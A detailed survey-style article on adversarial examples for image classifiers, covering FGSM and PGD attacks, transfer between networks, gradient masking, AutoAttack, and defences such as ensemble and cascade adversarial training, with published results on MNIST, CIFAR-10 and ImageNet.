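# Training neural networks on each other's adversarial examples as a defence

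## Adversarial examples, their transfer between networks, and standard adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-known case, the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after each pixel was changed by an amount too small to notice. Neural networks of almost every design are vulnerable to such examples. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In the standard form, those examples are generated using the network being trained. Other defences use one or more additional networks to supply the examples or labels, or to vote on the final classification.

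An adversarial example computed on one network often fools another, and all of these multi-network defences depend in some way on this transfer. Transfer is dangerous because it lets an attacker work without access to the target network. It also makes other networks useful to the defender, because their adversarial examples resemble the ones such an attacker would send.

### The attacker's budget and knowledge

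A classifier gives an input one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it assigns an image x to the correct class c. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for x as an image z that the classifier assigns to a class other than c and whose distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Distance here usually means the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), though some work uses Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm).

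How large a budget is depends on the dataset. MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Researchers commonly allow ε = 0.25 or 0.3, which is a large change, but a person can still read the digits because nearly every pixel is either fully inked or blank. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031.

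Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the network's real resistance, because a better attack could lower it.

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, divide this knowledge into four parts: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has all four and can compute the target's gradients directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks the parameters, so they train a surrogate network on similar data, compute adversarial examples on it and send them to the target. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence.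 A white-box attack is not necessarily adaptive, because an off-the-shelf attack can use a defended network's parameters without accounting for how the defence distorts its gradients.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It makes the adversarial image in a single step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

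Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss, which is high when the network gives y a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the method with an argument about linear models. If a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. This change grows with the number of inputs, so it can be large for an image with hundreds or thousands of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

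Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller stride:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

The image after t steps is xᵗ, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. The search usually starts at a random point inside the budget. PGD recomputes the slope of the loss at every step, so it can follow the loss where it curves, whereas FGSM extrapolates from the slope at the original image.

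### Standard adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts θ to lower the average loss on the perturbed images. In practice, each training update attacks a batch of images and then takes an ordinary training step on the results. Danskin's theorem implies that this step moves θ in a direction that lowers the adversarial loss if the inner search has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition strictly holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues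 found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

The formulation guarantees that if the loss is low at the worst perturbation, no perturbation within the budget fools the network. The guarantee doesn't hold if the loss is low only at the perturbation that some attack happened to find, so it depends on how well the inner search finds the worst one. A better search takes more computation, because each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass, about as much as an ordinary training update. With the seven PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, an update therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training, compared with twice as much with FGSM.

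In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, a type built from piecewise-linear units, on MNIST with an equal mix of clean images and FGSM examples at ε = 0.25, which take little compute to generate. Its error rate on FGSM examples was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% without adversarial training. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the control, so the improvement depended on the direction of the perturbation, not just its size. Adversarial examples also transferred between the two networks. Those computed on the original network gave 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, and those computed on the adversarially trained network gave 40.9% error on the original.

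The field started from those results, but the 17.9% error rate was measured against the same one-step attack the network had trained on. Mądry and colleagues later exposed the problem by training the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacking each version with its own gradients at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Under PGD, 7 steps | Under PGD, 20 steps |
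|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean photographs, so the examples were not hard for it. Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM produces such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them. PGD then fooled the network on every test image. When the perturbation budget is small, the loss is close to linear around each image and FGSM finds points near those PGD would find, so training with FGSM instead of PGD does little harm, but at a budget of 8/255 it fails completely.

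PGD is an approximation, and the evidence for it is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also found that robustness requires a larger network. A small one trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every input.

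### Why examples transfer

Suppose an attacker computes a perturbation δ on network A, the surrogate, and applies it to network B. If δ is small, B's loss rises by approximately the dot product of δ with B's gradient. Since δ follows A's gradient, the increase depends on how closely the two gradients align and on how large B's gradient is. Demontis and colleagues derive both factors from this linear approximation and add a third, the variability of the surrogate's loss. An attack computed on a complicated surrogate with a jagged loss tends to get stuck at a local maximum that B's loss doesn't have, so simpler surrogates often yield examples that transfer better. The group's experiments on digits, faces and Android malware support this.

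Gradients of independently trained networks partly agree. Mądry and colleagues trained one MNIST architecture twice from different random starting points and found that the two networks' gradients for the same image were somewhat correlated, while gradients for unrelated images were not. On CIFAR-10, PGD examples from a small, ordinarily trained network, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, cut the accuracy of an independently initialised copy to 6.6%.

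The leading explanation of the agreement is that the networks have learned some of the same input features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes robust features from non-robust ones. Robust features still predict the label after an adversary has perturbed the image. Non-robust features predict the label on ordinary data, but a small perturbation can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards both alike. Since non-robust features are properties of the data, two networks trained on similar data will tend to learn similar ones, and a perturbation that flips them in one network will flip them in the other.

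They tested the idea by perturbing each CIFAR-10 image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then giving it that wrong label. To a person, a image of a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on the ordinary, correctly labelled test set, where guessing would give 10% accuracy. It reached 63.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when all images of a class got the same wrong label. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the classes. They also trained five architectures on a set made this way with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The architectures that learned most from this set were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

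Shared features cannot explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built an attack that pushes one network towards a wrong class while keeping ten others correct. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it fooled its target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Ilyas and colleagues replied that a new network trained on these examples also learned almost nothing about the real classes, which seems to strengthen the link between transfer and useful features. Even so, Nakkiran's result implies that a defence could make a network resist every example made on other networks and still leave it with many weaknesses of its own.

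Transfer also varies considerably between pairs of networks. Mądry and colleagues note that near-total transfer between copies of one architecture is close to the worst case. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) links successful transfer to shared backbone architecture, pretraining and training data, and warns that a low success rate may reflect a badly matched source network more than a robust target.

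Adversarially trained networks are more vulnerable to examples made from each other than to examples made from ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained wide network had 87.3% accuracy on clean inputs and 86.0% on PGD examples from an ordinary network of the same design, but only 64.2% on examples from a second PGD-trained copy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds the same affinity across different architectures. The input regions to which classifiers are sensitive overlap consistently among adversarially trained models but barely overlap in pairs that include an ordinary one.

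Studies disagree on whether robust networks are also good sources of attacks on ordinary networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made on robust networks transfer widely, because they disturb meaningful parts of the image that many models rely on. *RobustBlack* (2024) finds that robust sources do worse against ordinary targets, and the 2017 transfer results of Mądry and colleagues are consistent with this. Differences in how strongly the sources were adversarially trained may explain some of the disagreement.

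### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Gradient masking is a defect that makes a network look robust because its gradients mislead the attack, even though adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that claimed white-box security, and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random, or too small or large to use. Gradient masking can be unintentional. Early adversarial training was once considered a white-box defence but was later found to rely on gradient masking too, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019).

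One reason PGD can fail is that the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the correct class approaches 1. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged but drives that probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with nothing to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, which kept 79.67% accuracy against an improved PGD on cross-entropy but only 40.22% against a combination of attacks.

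Some simple checks can catch gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists checks including that attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that do not, and that an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. By similar reasoning, a white-box attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack. The 2014 MNIST results narrowly fail this last check, because the adversarially trained network had 17.9% error on its own FGSM examples and 19.6% on those from the undefended network.

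AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, turned such precautions into a standard test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with long steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search towards each of nine wrong classes. Its loss divides the gap between the correct class and the target class by a gap among the highest scores, so rescaling the scores has no effect.
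- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

Under AutoAttack, an input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Earlier papers mostly used PGD or FGSM alone, with step sizes and iteration counts their authors chose, and PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss could each make it fail without warning. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under all four attacks combined.

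Differences between the component attacks' results can also indicate gradient masking. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient-based attacks left between 44.28% and 44.75% accuracy, Square Attack left 53.10%, and the four combined left 44.04%, three points below the published figure. This pattern is expected of a network without serious masking. On a 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues, the gradient-free Square Attack did the most damage, leaving 20.44% accuracy, while FAB failed on every image. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a "minimal test", which is appropriate because a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new defence.

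### What a second network can contribute

A second network can supply adversarial examples for training, performing part of the inner maximisation. Because its gradients do not depend on θ, the parameters of the network being trained, that network cannot weaken these examples by masking its own gradients. The best-known version is ensemble adversarial training, which uses fixed, pre-trained networks to generate the examples. However, a perturbation computed on another network is generally not the worst one for the network being trained.

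A peer network can instead supply the target labels, an idea borrowed from knowledge distillation, in which one network trains to match the output probabilities of another. The inner search may stay unchanged, but the network's target for the perturbed image becomes a spread of probabilities over the classes rather than a single correct class.

Alternatively, the second network can stay in use after training as part of an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks at test time in the hope that a perturbation that fools one will not fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with twelve maxout networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble had 91.1% error on FGSM examples computed against all twelve networks at ε = 0.25, and 87.9% on examples computed against just one. The difference was only about three percentage points because ordinary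 training had given the networks nearly the same weaknesses.

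## 2017: training on examples from fixed, pre-trained networks

Until 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training mainly on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied it to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Training on iterative attacks took a lot of compute at that scale and didn't help, so they trained Inception v3, a widely used image network, on a one-step attack. Contrary to their expectations, the trained network did not resist transfer attacks. Ensemble adversarial training grew out of the explanation for this failure.

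Their attack, Step-LL, is a variant of FGSM. It picks the class with the lowest predicted probability and changes every pixel by ε in the direction that makes this class more likely. Step-LL doesn't use the correct label, which prevents label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions. They chose ε at random for each image, up to 16 brightness levels out of 256, because a network trained at a single ε became robust only to that value.

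On Step-LL examples at the largest budget, the trained network gave the correct class the highest score on 73.9% of images (its top-1 accuracy), compared with 29.5% for an ordinary Inception v3. When the attack repeated the step several times, accuracy fell to 1.5% for the trained network and 0.7% for the ordinary one. However, these iterative examples transferred between networks less reliably than one-step examples, and an attacker without the network's parameters has to rely on transfer. A defence against one-step attacks therefore seemed sufficient against such an attacker.

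### A second way to lower the training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the problem to the training objective. Single-step adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x^{step}_\theta, y)\right]$$

where $x^{step}_\theta$ is the example that the one-step attack makes from x. The parameters θ enter twice, because the attack takes its gradient from the same network that is learning to classify the result. Training can therefore lower the loss by improving the network's classifications or by spoiling the attack.

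For a sufficiently expressive family of networks, this objective has at least two very different global minima. At one of them,

$$L(\theta, x^{step}_\theta, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0$$

The one-step attack comes close to the worst perturbation in the budget, and even that perturbation does no harm, so the network is robust. At the other,

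$$L(\theta, x^{step}_\theta, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

At this minimum, which Tramèr and colleagues call degenerate, the network classifies the attack's output correctly, but much more damaging perturbations exist within the same budget. A network can reach it if its loss curves so sharply near each image that the slope at the image poorly predicts the loss at a distance of ε. Both minima have the same low training loss, so the objective does not favour the robust one. Tramèr and colleagues compare the effect to reward hacking, in which a system maximises its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

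At the degenerate minimum, Step-LL examples made from the network's gradients become weak, so they should also do less damage to other networks. This differs from overfitting to the attack. If a network had only learned to recognise Step-LL examples, an attacker could still use its gradients to make effective ones.

### Evidence from the Inception networks

To test for the degenerate minimum, Tramèr and colleagues measured how much of the attainable loss Step-LL reaches. Because the true maximum is unknown, they used the loss reached by an iterative attack instead, and averaged the ratio over 1,000 test images. The ratio was 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for Kurakin and colleagues' network. The same training lowered it from 17% to 8% in a second architecture, Inception ResNet v2. An attack with a ratio of 19% can still succeed, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and a network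 misclassifies an image long before the loss peaks.

One-step and multi-step perturbations also pointed in less similar directions on the defended network, where their cosine similarity averaged 0.02, compared with 0.13 on the ordinary Inception v3. The defended network's gradients were larger on average (a norm of 0.17, compared with 0.10), so a very flat loss doesn't explain this; the loss was steep around the images, but in directions that didn't help an attacker.

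Transfer attacks confirmed the diagnosis. At ε = 16/256, the defended Inception v3 had 26.6% top-1 error on Step-LL examples computed on itself, but between 35.2% and 36.3% on those computed on four other networks, a sign of gradient masking. An undefended Inception v4 had 31.1% error on examples from the defended network, compared with 39.2% on examples from an ordinary Inception v3. This weaker transfer is also expected if training reached the degenerate minimum.

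If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built a one-step attack on this idea:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{adv} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y))$$

The vector z is Gaussian noise, so the first step moves each pixel up or down by α at random. The second step spends the rest of the budget along the gradient at the new point. The ImageNet version aims for the least likely class, as Step-LL does, and sets α to half of ε. It needs only one gradient computation. Top-1 error rates under white-box attack at ε = 16/256 were:

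| Network | Step-LL | Random step, then Step-LL | Two-step iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Using half the perturbation budget for random noise strengthened the attack on every network, although it would be expected to weaken it. The effect was by far the largest on the defended Inception v3, where the attack also beat the two-step attack, so a random first step worked better than one along the network's own gradient. On the defended Inception ResNet v2, the two-step attack was still stronger.

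### How ensemble adversarial training works

A stronger attack during training would make the degenerate minimum harder to reach, but at a high cost. Tramèr and colleagues instead took most of the adversarial examples from other networks. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train one or more ordinary networks on the same task and freeze their parameters.
2. For each batch, choose a source at random from the frozen networks and the network in training.
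3. Compute Step-LL examples on that source for half of the images in the batch, and leave the other half clean.
4. Update the network in training on the mixed batch, using the correct labels.

They trained one Inception v3 on adversarial examples from three sources: itself, a frozen ordinary Inception v3 and a frozen 50-layer ResNet. Another Inception v3 had a frozen Inception ResNet v2 as a fourth source. They also trained an Inception ResNet v2 on examples from itself, a frozen network of the same architecture and a frozen Inception v3. The network in training therefore supplied about a third of the adversarial examples when there were three sources and about a quarter when there were four.

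The frozen networks matter because of what their examples depend on. An example from frozen network j is

$$x^{adv}_j = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta_j, x, y_{LL}))$$

where $y_{LL}$ is the class network j finds least likely. The parameters θ of the network in training do not appear, so training can lower the loss on this example only by making the network classify it correctly. The network can still spoil the examples it makes from its own gradients, but doing so no longer helps on the other batches. Keeping the sources frozen is a choice, and *Simultaneous Adversarial Training* (2018) updates two networks together instead.

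This method can require little extra computation. A frozen network's gradient at a given training image never changes, so researchers can compute it once and store it. With n sources, only one batch in n then needs an extra forward and backward pass to make adversarial examples, whereas ordinary single-step adversarial training needs one for every batch. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the networks in memory, so they had to use batches of 16 images per machine rather than 32. Their Inception v3 networks converged after 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for Kurakin and colleagues' network, a difference they attribute to the smaller batches and harder examples.

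This accounting leaves out the training of the frozen networks. In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) object that the amount of training grows in proportion to the number of source networks. The objection is weaker on ImageNet, where pre-trained networks are easy to obtain, than on a new dataset, where the defender has to train each one.

### The theorem and its condition

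Tramèr and colleagues support the method with a result from domain adaptation, which studies models trained on data from some distributions and tested on data from another. Each training source $i$ defines a distribution $\mathcal{A}_i$ of perturbed images with their correct labels. A future attacker defines another distribution, $\mathcal{A}^*$. Informally, the theorem is that a network robust to the training attackers also has bounded error against the future attacker, provided that attacker is not much stronger, on average, than the training attackers.

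The formal version simplifies the setting by assuming that the network trains only on examples from the frozen sources. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network h in the family $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\left|\hat{R}(h,\mathcal{A}_{train}) - R(h,\mathcal{A}^*)\right| \le \mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{A}_{train},\mathcal{A}^*) + 2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(\mathcal{H}) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

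On the left is the gap between the average loss on N training examples and the expected loss against the future attacker. The Rademacher complexity, $\mathrm{Rad}_N(\mathcal{H})$, measures how easily the family can fit random noise, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. More training data therefore removes every term on the right except the discrepancy, which measures how much the future attack differs from the training attacks:

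$$\mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{H}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\;\Big(\sup_{g,\,h}\;\big|P_i(g,h) - P_*(g,h)\big|\Big)$$

Here P_i(g, h) is the share of source i's examples that networks g and h classify alike, and P_*(g, h) is the same share for the future attacker's examples. For each source, the formula finds the two networks in the family whose rate of agreement differs most between that source's examples and the attacker's, then averages these differences over the sources. The discrepancy is small if the order of networks by robustness is much the same under the future attack as under the training attacks. The guarantee therefore depends on how similar the future attack is to the training attacks as well as on its strength, and an attack that exploits different weaknesses can fall outside the guarantee without being stronger on average.

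The theorem doesn't require the future attacker to respect the ℓ∞ budget, but it is of little practical use by itself. Tramèr and colleagues give no estimate of the discrepancy for real networks. Since the discrepancy is defined as a worst case over every pair in the family, it could be close to its maximum of 1 for large networks, which would make the bound uninformative. They concede that stronger guarantees seem out of reach at ImageNet's scale, and they rely on experiments instead.

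### Results against transfer attacks on ImageNet

The test attacks came from an Inception v4 and two ResNets, none of which were used in training. Tramèr and colleagues ran five attack methods, including FGSM, the random-step attack and PGD, on each of these holdout models and on all three combined, making 20 attacks in total. The last column below gives the error rate under the most damaging of the 20. All figures are top-1 error rates, with ε = 16/256 for the attacks.

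| Network | Training | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, four sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
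| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, three sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Inception ResNet v2, the larger network, benefited most. The worst transfer attack raised its error above the clean level by 24.8 percentage points after ordinary training, 14.7 after single-step training and 6.8 after ensemble training. Ensemble training lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.6 points, compared with 1.6 or 2.2 points for Inception v3, depending on the ensemble. The defended Inception ResNet v2 also won the first round of a 2017 competition among defences.

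FGSM produced the most damaging transfer attacks in the test. Iterative and random-step attacks, which do more damage when computed with the target's own gradients, transferred less well. The three holdout models differed in architecture from the defended networks, but all had ordinary training, like the frozen sources. Tramèr and colleagues also computed examples on one defended network, the Inception v3 trained with four sources, and these did not fool the Inception v3 trained with three. Later transfer attacks, including some computed on networks with multi-step adversarial training, did considerably more damage.

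### Whether decoupling or diversity produced the gain

Adding frozen networks decouples the examples from the parameters of the network being trained and makes the perturbations more diverse. Going from one source to three lowered Inception v3's worst transfer error from 40.8% to 34.0%. Adding a fourth lowered it only to 33.4%, a difference that could be sampling noise on 10,000 test images. It also raised white-box Step-LL error from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that decoupling is the main benefit and that diversity adds a marginal improvement at most.

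The ImageNet comparison can't fully establish this, because going from one source to three introduced both changes at once. The MNIST experiments separate the two changes better, since they include networks trained with a single frozen source of the same architecture. The table gives the highest error rate among 12 transfer attacks at ε = 0.3.

| MNIST architecture | Single-step training | One frozen source | Three frozen sources |
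|---|---|---|---|
| A: convolutional | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| B: convolutional, with input dropout | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| C: convolutional, with tanh units | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| D: fully connected | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

For A and C, one frozen network produced most or all of the gain, which supports decoupling. D did worse with one frozen network and improved only with three. Its average error over the 12 attacks followed the same pattern, rising from 23.5% to 28.0% with one frozen network and falling to 15.6% with three.

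The difference probably reflects how badly each network had masked its gradients. After single-step training, the one-step attack reached about 0% of the iterative attack's loss on A and C, but 16% on D, which behaves almost linearly. D had less masking for a frozen source to prevent, so the variety of examples mattered more. B also had relatively little masking. Its input dropout, which deletes random pixels during training, already varied the perturbations, and removing the dropout lowered the ratio from 8% to 1%. Decoupling therefore seems to help most where single-step training has badly masked the gradients, while diversity can help in other cases.

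Tramèr and colleagues also checked directly that the masking had decreased. On ImageNet, Step-LL reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss on the three-source Inception v3 and 18% on the four-source one, compared with 7% after single-step training and 19% for the ordinary network. A two-step iterative attack again beat the random-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the four-source network's 43.3% white-box error to the smaller share of white-box examples in training, but the reduced masking should also contribute, because a one-step attack should work better on a network whose gradients are more informative.

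Another test counted up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations per image that each fooled the network. On the ordinary Inception v3, it found more than 50 for 30% of the images. On the single-step-trained network, with a perturbation budget of at least 10 brightness levels, it found none for about 80% of images, but 90 or more for most of the rest. Because the test searches for directions aligned with the gradient, finding none is consistent with gradient masking. After ensemble training, only a small fraction of images had a large set of adversarial directions.

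### What the defence does not cover

Less masking did not make the networks robust to white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that under iterative and random-step attacks, the networks' error rates were similar to those of the single-step-trained Inception v3, which had 64.8% error under the random-step attack. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, report top-1 accuracy under the worst of several targeted white-box attacks on ImageNet, with up to ten steps and budgets up to 16/255. Accuracy was 1.3% for ensemble adversarial training, 1.5% for single-step training and 0.7% for ordinary training. Their own version of PGD training reached only 3.9%, so white-box robustness at this budget was hard to achieve with other methods too.

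*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) later compared eight ImageNet networks, including a publicly released Inception v3 with ensemble training. A PGD-trained network with added denoising layers was the most robust under white-box attack. Its clean accuracy on the 1,000 test images was 64.3%, compared with 73.5% for the ensemble-trained network, although the two also differ in architecture.

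Tramèr and colleagues defend the narrower aim by arguing that attackers often lack the network's parameters and that such attackers are easier to resist. They limit the claim to attackers who do not query the target network. An attacker who can see the network's confidence scores could estimate its gradient from small changes to the input and then use the random-step attack.

Vivek and colleagues exposed another gap by testing each network against copies of itself saved throughout training. They computed FGSM examples on every copy and recorded the finished network's lowest accuracy on any one copy's examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network with single-step training kept 44.04% accuracy at ε = 8/255, while three ensemble-trained versions of the same architecture kept between 35.65% and 37.43%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 56.09% for single-step training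 and between 53.96% and 56.11% for ensemble training, though the ensemble-trained networks there used a deeper architecture. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the ensemble-trained networks kept at least 31.01%, compared with 22.87% for single-step training. Partly trained networks evidently produce perturbations unlike those of the finished networks used as frozen sources, and the theorem gives no guarantee against attacks that differ in this way.

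Vivek and colleagues proposed using the saved copies as the training sources, which supplies decoupled examples without pre-training other networks. On their test, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose to 79.28%. However, the test uses the same kind of example as the training. On CIFAR-100, their network was also more accurate at 16/255 (67.41%) than at 8/255 (65.43%), a pattern they associate with label leaking. The improvement may therefore be weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

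### Avoiding the degenerate minimum with a single network

Tramèr and colleagues also tried training on their random-step attack. An MNIST network trained this way had over 90% accuracy on random-step examples but only 18.0% under a 20-step PGD attack, so the random step seemed useful for attack but not for defence.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a slightly different random step does work. Before applying FGSM, they change each pixel by a random amount chosen uniformly between −ε and +ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, FGSM training from the original image gave 0.00% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. The uniform random start gave 44.01%, with nearly the same clean accuracy and training time.

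Wong and colleagues blame the earlier failure on a more restricted random start and step size. When α is half of ε, Tramèr and colleagues' formula changes each pixel by exactly −ε, 0 or +ε, apart from clipping at the limits of the pixel range. A network can overfit to such a narrow set of perturbations, which Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. They reproduced the failure with uniform starts by doubling the step size, which pushed the perturbations back to the edge of the budget and returned PGD accuracy to 0.00%.

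A random start can therefore avoid the degenerate minimum without a second network, and at this smaller budget it gave white-box robustness that ensemble adversarial training had not achieved on ImageNet. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) pursues the same goal with penalties that discourage gradient masking, and reports results on a par with multi-step training.

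However, the random start does not fully prevent catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) finds that gradients at nearby points agree closely when training begins, which explains why FGSM works at first, but that this agreement can collapse later. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), random starts delayed catastrophic overfitting from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th, so training still had to stop early.

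## 2017 to 2023: networks that learn from each other's examples

In ensemble adversarial training, the adversarial examples come from ordinary networks that stay fixed while the defended network learns. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, instead took examples from a network that had already gone through adversarial training. A year later Zukang Liao, in *Simultaneous Adversarial Training*, trained two networks at once, each on examples computed from the other's current parameters. Cascade training made networks more resistant to transfer attacks and some white-box attacks, while Liao's method helped mainly against other networks' examples.

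### Cascade training

Cascade training is based on a pattern in how iterative adversarial examples transfer between networks. Na and colleagues trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, some normally and others with Kurakin and colleagues' single-step adversarial training. They then attacked these networks at ε = 16/255 with examples from separately initialised copies and measured the targets' accuracies.

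| Source of the examples | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one-step FGSM | 16.2% | 66.7% |
| Adversarially trained network, one-step FGSM | 31.6% | 82.7% |
| Ordinary network, iterative FGSM | 2.7% | 55.8% |
| Adversarially trained network, iterative FGSM | 60.1% | 28.5% |

One-step examples from the adversarially trained source were weaker against both targets than those from the other source, as expected from gradient masking. Iterative examples were most effective against networks with the same kind of training as their source, a pattern Mądry and colleagues had also seen between PGD-trained networks.

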